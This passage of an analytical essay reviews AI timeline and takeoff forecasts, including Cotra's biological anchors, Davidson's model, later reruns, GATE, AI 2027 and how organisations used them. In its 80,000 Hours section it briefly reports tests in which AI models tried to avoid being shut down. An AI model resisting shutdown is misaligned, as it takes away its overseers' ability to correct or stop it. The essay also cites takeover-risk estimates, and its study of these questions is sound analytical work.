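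They also questioned the shape of her new distribution, which put nearly 4% probability on each year from 2036 to 2040 and then 1% on each year through the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending was growing fast because it had started low. If the boom hadn't produced transformative AI by the 2040s or 2050s, she argued, companies would already be spending tens of billions on training and would struggle to keep increasing that spending.

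Her reasons did not include a direct increase in the underlying rate of algorithmic progress. A reader who had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch and others that newer data suggested algorithms doubled in efficiency every year asked whether she still thought it took 2.5 years. Her 2.5-year estimate later turned out to be the largest error in her growth rates.

### Hobbhahn's adjusted version

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, made the same criticism and quantified it. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (late 2022), he reran Cotra's model with algorithms doubling in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, instead of the 2 to 3.5 she had assumed. His median was about 2036, and he gave a 10% chance by about 2025.

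Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation per second, while Hobbhahn's best guess was about a third of the brain's. This change probably mattered more than the one to algorithms. By her rule of thumb, it cuts the training requirement about a thousandfold, which alone moves the crossing in the medium-horizon calculation from 2044 to about 2035. Hobbhahn also moved weight away from the genome and evolution anchors, and he assumed slightly slower progress in chip prices than Cotra had, which pushed his date later.

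He also objected that Cotra had entered the halving times for chip prices and algorithms as single values. A forecaster who is unsure whether algorithms halve the compute requirement every year or every three years should include that uncertainty in the model, which widens the range of dates. Hobbhahn hadn't fixed this either, so he adjusted for it by hand, along with wars, pandemics and anything else he hadn't thought of, which moved his personal median later, to about 2041. In December 2023 he dropped this caution and wrote that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

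### Crox reruns the takeoff model

John Crox made the most detailed update to Davidson's model in February 2025. He had several years of measurements that Davidson had lacked, and he changed the model's growth rates and starting point.

Crox took his growth rates from Epoch, which estimated that the computation in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming three times as efficient. Together these multiplied effective compute by about 12 each year, compared with about 2.5 under the original settings. He couldn't enter the higher figure directly, because the model calculates software progress from research effort. He kept Davidson's estimate that each doubling of research produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and raised the growth of research effort to 2.4 times a year, since 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3. This assumes that efficiency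 rose quickly because research effort grew quickly. If instead each unit of research yields more than Davidson thought, automating research with AI would speed up progress more than the rerun implies.

As his starting point, Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could already automate 2.5% of AI research. In Davidson's best-guess run, AI reached 1% only at 10^30 FLOP. Crox kept Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation, so the requirement for full automation fell from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32.

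| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Interactive model, 2023 | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Higher starting share only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox called the growth rates uncontroversial but the 2.5% starting share more debatable, and he admitted that it was hard to ground in data. His best evidence was a METR test in which late-2024 models matched human researchers who had worked for about four hours on machine learning problems. The 2.5% also describes AI research, but it is used to set the requirement for automating all cognitive tasks. AI research is easier to automate than most work in Davidson's model, so using the figure this way makes full automation look somewhat closer than it should.

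His headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios he built in a spreadsheet, not the model's output. He made growth slow from 2025 in the spreadsheet because companies would otherwise each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres after 2030. The spreadsheet leaves out most of the feedback between AI and research, and he added the final acceleration by hand. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028 and the conservative one in about 2035. In the aggressive scenario, AI could already do 10% of AI research in 2024 and would do all of it by the end of 2026, which events have all but ruled out. In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, which is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic.

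The faster growth also shortens takeoff, even without any contribution from AI. Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude takes ten years to cross if growth is 2.5 times a year, and less than four years if it is 12 times a year.

### Alexander's diagnosis

In February 2026, Alexander used Crox's comparison to explain on Astral Codex Ten why the timelines report had put the date so late. He wrote that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, but had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when they had improved by 200%. Overall, they had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it had grown by a factor of 10.7.

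These numbers differ from Crox's at both ends. The 10.7 is the product of 3.6 times more computation and 3.0 times better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had also expected 3.6, but for the two combined. Crox had used Epoch's headline rate of four to five times for computation. Epoch's separate figures for spending and chip efficiency multiply to only about 3.5, so the total depends on which of its estimates one uses.

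The lower figures are harder to reconcile. Crox's figure of 2.5 is for the opening settings of the interactive takeoff model. Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.6 a year, close to Crox's figure and well below Alexander's 3.6. She expected spending to rise much faster before 2025, so an average that includes those years would be higher.

The choice affects the date a good deal. Alexander described the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a steady growth factor g per year, covering it takes 12 / log10(g) years:

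| Growth in effective compute per year | Source of the figure | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Crox, original interactive model | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | Alexander, what Cotra and Davidson expected | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | Alexander, from Epoch's data | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 times | Crox, from Epoch's data | 11 | 2031 |

The 3.6 figure gives a date ten years before Cotra's median, while 2.5 gives nearly the same date as her median. Her model was more complicated than steady growth, with limits on both spending and algorithms, but the table suggests that Alexander's comparison understates how slow her forecast was. The two measured rates have nearly the same effect.

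Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet halved every 16 months, and Cotra's other evidence on algorithms didn't show much faster progress. Software for linear programming, a standard optimisation problem, had halved its solving time every 13 months, and Christiano read a 2013 survey of six fields as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then assumed even slower progress, whereas Epoch's estimate of a threefold gain a year is equivalent to a halving every seven and a half months.

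Alexander's explanation is that the pace of progress depends on the task. Later research found that it varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones, where many remain. Matching AlexNet's performance was an easy task by 2019, while advancing the frontier of AI was a hard one. The benchmark understated progress, although Cotra had expected the opposite.

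In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defended Cotra, arguing that she had used the only study available and that rounding its result towards faster progress would still have given a rate that was far too slow. That is mostly fair, but a commenter on her 2022 update pointed out that the same study had reported faster gains for some transformers and some systems trained by trial and error. These resembled the AI she was forecasting more closely than an image classifier did.

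Alexander overstated the case when he claimed that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Cotra capped the total savings from algorithms, and for the medium-horizon anchor the cap was a thousandfold. In the hand calculation, algorithms reach that cap in 2040, four years before the training run becomes affordable. If they had improved threefold every year, they would have reached it in 2026, but the requirement would still have been 3 × 10^31 FLOP, and the affordable run would still have reached that size in 2044.

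Faster algorithms bring forward the anchors that become affordable before the limit applies, such as the short-horizon one, but they don't move the most heavily weighted anchor unless someone also raises the limit. This fits Crox's rerun, in which growth in computation and algorithms together accounts for about half of the change and the rest comes from deciding that the target was nearer.

Alexander also concluded that the anchor based on seconds was ruled out, since AI had passed that point without becoming AGI. METR measures AI systems by how long a human would need for the tasks they can complete about half the time, and by early 2026 the best systems were handling tasks of several hours. But Cotra's horizon describes how a model is trained, not how long a task it can do afterwards. A model can learn from one-second examples and then do an hour's work. The evidence against the short-horizon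 anchor would be a training run of about 10^31 FLOP, adjusted for better algorithms, that failed to produce transformative AI, and nobody had trained such a model.

He thought the choice between horizons mattered little compared with twelve orders of magnitude. But the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders apart, more than half that distance. Faster growth does reduce the disagreement in years, because seven orders take about thirteen years at 3.6 times a year and about seven years at 10.7.

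### Where the algorithms of 2020 stood

These corrections all concern the speed of progress or the distance left, but David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's article, questioned how Cotra had located the starting point. She had estimated that machine learning algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. That gap is larger than the single order of magnitude in her figure for running speed, but it rests on the same kind of comparison between human inventions and nature.

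Schneider-Joseph noted that the comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a computer chip's energy use with the brain's. Hardly any depended on the state of machine learning in 2020. He argued that the same exercise would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, despite enormous improvement in algorithms in between. Alexander found the point interesting and repeated it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, where he asked whether everyone had missed it.

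Earlier critics had doubted that the gap between natural and artificial designs was constant. Schneider-Joseph's objection holds even if the gap is constant, because a constant gap is not evidence of how far algorithms had come by a given year. The problem also grows with the rate of algorithmic progress. On Cotra's assumptions, twenty years of better algorithms amount to two or three orders of magnitude, not far outside her stated uncertainty, while at Epoch's rate they amount to more than nine.

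Crox's method avoids this problem because it starts from what AI systems can do now and estimates how far they still have to go. His 2.5% is a guess, but someone estimating the same quantity in 2000 would have said zero.

### Cotra's later dates

Cotra has continued to revise her estimates. In an exchange with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she put her dates a year or two later than his, which implies a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. In her 2020 model, the chance of transformative AI by 2028 was about 5%. Comparing the two overstates the change, because the newer dates are for a weaker milestone.

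In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's best expert in every domain, and said the most likely outcome for the year was "nothing too crazy".

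One of Ajeya Cotra's smaller forecasts was out of date within about a month. She had expected that the best AI at the end of 2026 would complete software tasks that take a person 24 hours about half the time. In February METR, where she now works, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do this for 12-hour tasks, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she raised her forecast for December to more than 100 hours. She kept her estimate of a 10% chance of automated AI research by then, but thought it much more likely within three to five years.

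That same month she told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, that AI better than the top human experts at every task done remotely from a computer would probably arrive in the early 2030s. She didn't restate her median for transformative AI. But in 2022 she had counted AI as transformative if it could automate most AI research, and the system she now described could do more than that, so her median under the 2022 definition can no longer be 2040.

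## Later forecasting models built on the same framework

Crox and Hobbhahn put new numbers into existing models. From 2025, other forecasters built new models, mostly on the structure Cotra and Davidson used. The newer models differ mainly in how they estimate the effective compute that human-level AI requires.

### GATE

Epoch AI, which had programmed Davidson's takeoff model, released its own model in March 2025. Its paper, *GATE* (2025), places AI development inside a model of the world economy. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of consumption over time.

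Epoch took the training requirement from Cotra. The default for training AI that can do every task is 10^36.5 FLOP, about three times Davidson's central estimate. Users can vary it between 10^33 and 10^41 FLOP, a range also based on Cotra's distribution. Epoch started from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain to set the computation needed to run AI on the hardest tasks, and it used Davidson's figure for the returns to chip research.

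Epoch seems to have carried Cotra's number over without adjusting it. She stated her requirement for the algorithms of 2020, while GATE measures effective compute in units of 2025 software. The paper cites algorithmic progress in language models of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which would have made the requirement about a hundred times smaller by 2025. The missing adjustment is small beside a range of eight orders of magnitude, but it pushes the date later.

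In Davidson's model, AI takes over research tasks directly. In GATE it helps mainly by making the world richer, so that there is more money for research:

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × (research spending)^0.14 ÷ (efficiency so far)^0.32

A tenfold rise in spending makes software improve only about 1.4 times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by a fifth.

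With its median settings, Epoch AI's GATE model gives an AGI date of 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In its announcement, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI warns that the model's results are not its own forecasts and lists some unrealistic behaviour, including a planner who immediately invests 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI. Spending on that scale must bring the AGI date forward a good deal.

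Epoch AI published two outside reviews of GATE. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who had compared timelines with Cotra, spent about three hours on his review and skipped or skimmed parts of the paper. In *Comments from Ryan*, he praised the paper's account of how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. But he called its assumptions about takeoff "fatal" because, as far as he could tell, they amounted to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median, and he couldn't easily see what the model added to Davidson's.

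The economist Ben Golub was far more favourable and recommended publication. His main concern was that GATE treats as fixed how well human work and AI complement each other, even though that relationship will probably change as AI improves. Neither written review mentions the training requirement taken from Cotra, though Greenblatt also left comments on a copy of the paper.

### Task length in place of the brain

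The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, abandoned the comparison with the brain. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland co-wrote the forecasts behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland had been among the most pessimistic reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

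The main replacement for the anchors in these forecasts was METR's "time horizon". METR collects software tasks, measures how long skilled people take to complete each one, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a system's chance of success to the time a person needs, regardless of how long the system itself takes. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% in the stricter version that these forecasts use.

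The length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling at a fairly steady rate, so a forecaster could extend the trend to the length that corresponds to a chosen ability. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* did this for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. Its second method estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work.

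This approach replaced one difficult judgement with another, the time horizon an AI would need to be a superhuman coder. Lifland thought it was ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Those lengths are about six doublings apart, or two and a half years if each doubling takes five months. That gap is still smaller than the one between Cotra's short and long horizons.

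The forecasts also assumed that AI would speed up research before it could do all the research itself, and would speed it up much more after that. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* estimated that human researchers alone would need 19 years to get from AI that matches the best of them to AI that is vastly better. If AI multiplied the pace of research by 25 at the start and by 250 at the end, this step would take about four months. The forecast estimated that the next step, to superintelligence, would take human researchers alone 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million.

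The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Jurkovic's own median was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes in the model. FutureSearch, a forecasting company the project had asked for independent estimates, gave 2033, as Schwarz wrote in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. One of the authors explained in a reply to *Comments on AI 2027* that the year in the title was roughly the single year they thought most likely. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it had also been close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

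### A physicist reads the code

Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027 before publication, but the most thorough criticism of its timelines came afterwards. In mid-2025, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym worked through the code and objected mainly to the shape of the curve for task length. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and about as much to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

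The second curve reaches infinity on a definite date. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so a first doubling of five months leads to an infinite horizon in just over four years. The forecasters expected something like this because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. But the physicist showed that the data couldn't identify the curve. Two accelerating curves with the same number of parameters both fitted METR's points closely, but one reached infinity by 2030, when the other still gave a horizon of a few months.

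He also found that every simulation started from the same 15-minute horizon, despite the wide error bars on METR's measurements, and that a graph the authors had circulated didn't match what the model usually produced. The authors accepted his point about the graph and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They conceded that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the second method. Lifland, who had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, still disagreed with the critic about the method as a whole.

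The exchange had some effect on the forecast. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. He describes the change in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

### Why the forecast moved later

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. Like Cotra and Davidson, the group used effective compute, but it estimated the requirement from METR's time horizons. It related the horizons to effective compute, guessed the horizon at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, and found the corresponding amount of effective compute. It argued that AI's performance on benchmarks had become better evidence than comparison with the brain. The model covers only research on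 AI software, leaving out the chip research and the effect of automation on the wider economy that Davidson had included. Lifland shortened his own estimate of takeoff to account for these omissions.

With median inputs, the old time-horizon method had given January 2027 for the superhuman coder if growth in task length accelerated and September 2028 if it didn't. The new model gave December 2031. The authors divided the five-year difference from the earlier date as follows:

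| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about growth in task length | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and workforce | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

Part of the largest item was a mistake. The 2025 model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. Diminishing returns prevent this, and Davidson's 2023 model had included them, but the AI 2027 forecasters left them out and later had to add them. Another part was a bug in how the code estimated AI's contribution between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder.

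The authors attributed more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's personal median forecast for AGI also moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most-likely year with the new median.

Kokotajlo was nervous about relying so heavily on one benchmark. The people METR timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and because of how METR fits its curve, a system that improves on some tasks can occasionally get a shorter measured horizon. His forecast also still depended heavily on the shape of the growth curve. With his other inputs fixed, replacing accelerating growth with plain exponential growth moved his forecast for full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034, a change as large as the whole December revision.

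### Shorter again in 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The term means the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mainly credits faster progress on METR's tasks. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needed from three years to one.

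A simplified calculation shows the effect of those two changes. If the best system has a horizon of one hour, reaching one working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings, or under four years at the new pace. Reaching three working years at the old pace takes nearly six years.

Later in 2026 the group added two more ways to set the requirement, because it now doubted that any particular horizon corresponds to an automated coder. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which the group trusts most, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months.

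The length of the wait depends on the uplift from AI, which nobody has measured well. An internal survey at Anthropic suggested an uplift of 4, which would cut the wait to 13 months, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 at the low end, which would stretch the wait to nearly four years, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. All of these dates also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

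### After AI does the research

In 2025 Davidson returned to the question of accelerating software progress on a fixed stock of chips in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written with Houlden. They assume that AI can already do all AI research, so they need no estimate of the training required for human-level AI and give no date for its arrival.

In Davidson's 2023 model, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.74 times as much research as the last. But if AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The next doubling therefore takes about 87% as long (1.74/2), and progress accelerates. If each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last, progress would slow down.

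The AI Futures Project describes Davidson and Houlden as relying mainly on trends in the falling amount of computation AI needs to reach a given level of performance, adjusted upward for new abilities. The project preferred to estimate how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In AI 2027, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the December model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if better taste is the only thing driving progress, although doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

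### What agreement between the models is worth

| Model | Source of the training requirement | How AI helps research | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, March 2025 | Cotra's brain-based distribution | Economic growth pays for more research | 2034 for all tasks, though Epoch doesn't offer it as a forecast |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | METR task lengths, or RE-Bench plus gaps | Speeds it up well before full automation | 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder |
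| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | METR task lengths | Less early help, with diminishing returns | About 2032 for a superhuman coder |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | None needed | AI already does all of it | None |

GATE can't confirm Cotra's or Davidson's training requirement, because it includes Cotra's. AI Futures used a separate method and reached dates not far from those of Davidson's model with updated inputs. That is some evidence for the dates, but less than it seems, because Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, like the AI Futures forecast, relied on METR's measurements, using a METR test to judge what AI could already do. FutureSearch, the outside forecaster, acknowledges that it also relied heavily on METR's time horizons. An error in METR's measurements would affect all three forecasts, much as an error in Cotra's distribution affected the earlier models.

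Forecasts with similar dates can also disagree about the target. GATE starts from a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Alexander took from Epoch's data, the largest run would reach about 7 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030, more than five orders of magnitude short of GATE's requirement. Someone who expects AGI around 2030 is therefore assuming that it needs much less compute than GATE requires, unless they expect AI to speed up its own development enormously in the last few years before then.

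The people overlap as well. Greenblatt reviewed GATE, and Kokotajlo moved his median to late 2029 in August 2025 after a conversation with Greenblatt. Alexander rewrote the text of AI 2027 and later diagnosed the errors in Cotra's report. In 2021, Lifland's timelines were roughly the same as Karnofsky's, with a median of 2060, and he thinks Cotra's 2022 revision may have contributed to his later move to 2038. This overlap makes their arguments likely to share some mistakes, though it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

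In 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that task length, coding uplift and revenue had "independently" given nearly the same date for an automated coder. The three methods use different data, but the same few people chose the inputs for all of them. They acknowledged that they might unconsciously have picked numbers that fitted their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first. Kokotajlo had lengthened his estimated doubling time for uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, and Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before choosing his own inputs.

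## How other organisations used the reports and whether they followed the revisions

Forecasters who built new models needed numbers from the reports as inputs. Most other organisations wanted something less precise, such as a reason to think that AI could matter within a few decades, or a clear account of how it might go wrong. For those purposes, changing the median forecast from 2050 to 2040, or the risk estimate from 5% to 10%, often made little difference.

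### Explaining the case to newcomers

In 2021 Karnofsky presented the timelines report to general readers in "The Most Important Century", a series of essays arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history. He gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, and called the biological anchors framework the main factor in those forecasts. Karnofsky was still at Open Philanthropy, but people outside it went on to quote these figures.

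Karnofsky's dates were later than Cotra's, which he summarised on Cold Takes as a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Yet he thought her dates were more likely to be too late than too early, because engineers might find much cheaper methods than brute-force training and because she had been too cautious about how hard it is to train AI on the tasks that matter. He preferred to err on the late side anyway. He also relied on a survey of AI researchers, which implied a 50% chance by 2060, his own median year.

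One of Karnofsky's arguments used Cotra's comparisons between AI models and brains but not her dates. By her estimates, GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain, and a model 100 to 1,000 times larger would be within range of a human's. Karnofsky expected models of that size to do anything a person can do with about a second of thought. He thought this could be valuable enough to set off a surge of investment, which would bring further breakthroughs. Investment did surge, and this argument has held up much better than the 2055 forecast.

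At least one group of outsiders checked his use of the report. *Red-teaming* here means looking for faults in someone's reasoning on purpose, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* found his reading of Cotra accurate. It also set out how widely her own scenarios varied:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
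| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Karnofsky's median of 2060 was later than Cotra's best guess. In 2022 she moved her personal median earlier, to the date in her aggressive scenario.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours publishes profiles of global problems and ranks them to help readers choose what to work on. In the August 2022 edition of *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton guessed that there was around a 10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He concluded that AI was a bigger threat to humanity's long-term prospects than any other issue the organisation knew of. He based the 10% on other people's estimates, and added that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%.

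Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10% three months earlier, but Hilton's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI over a century, not only those caused by power-seeking systems before 2070.

Hilton and Carlsmith differ more in their estimates than in their arguments. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* describes the danger as coming from systems with the same three features as Carlsmith's APS systems.

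Hilton thanked 48 people for comments on the profile, including Carlsmith, Cotra and four of the twelve reviewers of the power-seeking report (Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nanda). The list included none of the four philosophers who had reviewed the report. Many informed people therefore read the profile before publication, but several of them had already worked on the same argument.

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi 2025) replaced Hilton's profile. Fenwick and Qureshi say in a note that they drew heavily on Carlsmith. Qureshi said the 2022 edition made a mostly theoretical case, while the new one draws on recent experiments, such as tests in which AI models tried to avoid being shut down.

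They organised the case as five claims. The claim that people will build advanced systems with long-term goals covers Carlsmith's premises on timelines and incentives. They split his single premise on the difficulty of alignment into two claims, one on why such systems might seek power and one on why people might deploy them anyway. A fourth claim combines his last three premises, on how power-seeking could lead to disempowerment and catastrophe. They included the remaining claim, that work on the problem is neglected and can make progress, because their readers are choosing careers.

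Fenwick and Qureshi don't attach a probability to any of the claims. For the overall risk, they list estimates from Carlsmith, his reviewers, the superforecasters and several surveys, but offer no figure of their own. They argue that even a 1% chance of something as bad as human extinction deserves to be taken very seriously. By that standard it doesn't matter whether Carlsmith's answer is 5% or 10%, so the important disagreement is with people who put the risk well below 1%, as four of his twelve reviewers did.

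The new profile relies much less on Cotra's timelines report, but it recommends her essays on how AI training could go wrong. For dates, it uses 80,000 Hours' own case that AGI could arrive by 2030, and it illustrates recent progress with METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them had shortened their estimates and none was especially reliable, which gives an organisation that accepts this view little reason to plan around any single forecast.

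### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

Among AI developers, Google DeepMind made the clearest use of the reports. In April 2025 it published its approach to keeping AGI safe, which rests on five stated assumptions. One is that highly capable AI could arrive soon, though the timing is uncertain. Another is that AI might speed up AI research, and so its own improvement. The company cited Open Philanthropy's work in support of both.

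On timing, it quoted Cotra's original forecast and her 2022 update, and Davidson's median of 2043 and his 8% chance by 2036. It also cited three surveys of AI researchers and several older forecasts, including one from 1970 that predicted a machine as intelligent as a person by 1993, give or take ten years.

The company concluded that a wide range of dates is plausible, including some before 2030, and that it needed an "anytime" approach. It therefore concentrated on safety measures that developers can build into current kinds of models whenever they are needed, and left out more fundamental research that could take many years to produce results.

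Cotra's estimates gave this conclusion some support, but the argument leads to the same plan without any of Open Philanthropy's figures. Google DeepMind singled out a Metaculus forecast as evidence for short timelines. The forecast was about a strict version of the Turing test, in which three judges spend 24 hours in total interviewing people and an AI without knowing which is which. Forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI would fool at least two of the judges by 2029, up from 26% in May 2020.

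The revision made Cotra's work more relevant. Google DeepMind defined timelines as short if AI matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks before the end of the decade. Cotra's original model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance by 2030, and her update nearly doubled that. The two thresholds aren't identical, and Google DeepMind warned that forecasters define advanced AI in slightly different ways.

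Davidson's work on takeoff mattered more to the plan. The company quoted his median of three years, then asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own software on a fixed stock of chips, which Davidson called a "software-only singularity". This depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

Google DeepMind used a 2024 analysis by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which estimated r for several kinds of software, instead of Davidson's own estimate of 1.25. For computer chess, which has the best data, the analysis found an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. For fields such as computer vision and linear programming, its median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

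At the chess estimate of 0.83, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, whereas in Davidson's case each took 13% less time. But the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so it doesn't rule out acceleration. The company called acceleration plausible and concluded that if AI progress speeds up, safety work will have to speed up too, with AI doing much of it. This is the best example of an organisation taking an idea from the reports, testing it against other evidence and basing its plans on what the evidence still supported.

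It was less careful with the main figures. It gave 2043 as Davidson's date for transformative AI, but that is his date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. It also paired his three-year takeoff with a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute, but his model's run with a gap that size took five years. The three-year figure comes from simulations with a median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude. Neither error affects the plan, and both are easy to make when working from a summary.

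The company also cited Epoch AI's GATE model as recent work supporting the view that growth above 30% a year by 2045 is plausible. GATE and Davidson's model both depend on Cotra's training requirement, so the three citations are not independent evidence.

### Talks, teaching and a rerun

Some of the organisations associated with the reports only listened to talks. GovAI hosted one by Davidson in March 2023, chaired by Garfinkel, then its acting director. Garfinkel had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.4% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, so the talk is little evidence that GovAI had adopted Open Philanthropy's outlook.

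That September Davidson spoke at Anthropic. In his transcript, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, he estimated that better software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He said software progress might become ten times faster once AI could do all AI research, and discussed the bottlenecks that might prevent this. He noted that the content didn't necessarily reflect the views of Anthropic or its staff. Nothing in the transcript shows that Anthropic based its plans on his argument.

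Davidson reached a larger audience through an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*. Asked how worried he was, he said that about a year earlier he had put the chance of an AI takeover by 2070 at a little above 10%, and that he would now say close to 20%. This gave listeners a newer estimate for nearly the same question Carlsmith had asked, with the same end date.

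Others turned the reports into teaching material. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* is a visual guide to Cotra's model. Its author thanked Cotra and Jaime Sevilla for detailed feedback, but the guide still gave two of Cotra's weights wrongly. *Power-Seeking AI*, a 2022 workshop poster by Martin and Ward at Imperial College London, identified APS systems as the source of most of the risk and showed how to estimate the probability of disaster by a given year, premise by premise.

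In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about some of the quantities Cotra used in the timelines report. It later put their answers into her model in place of her own.

| Chance by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, her inputs | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Cotra's model, some inputs from superforecasters | 3% | 20% | 61% |
| Superforecasters asked directly about AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

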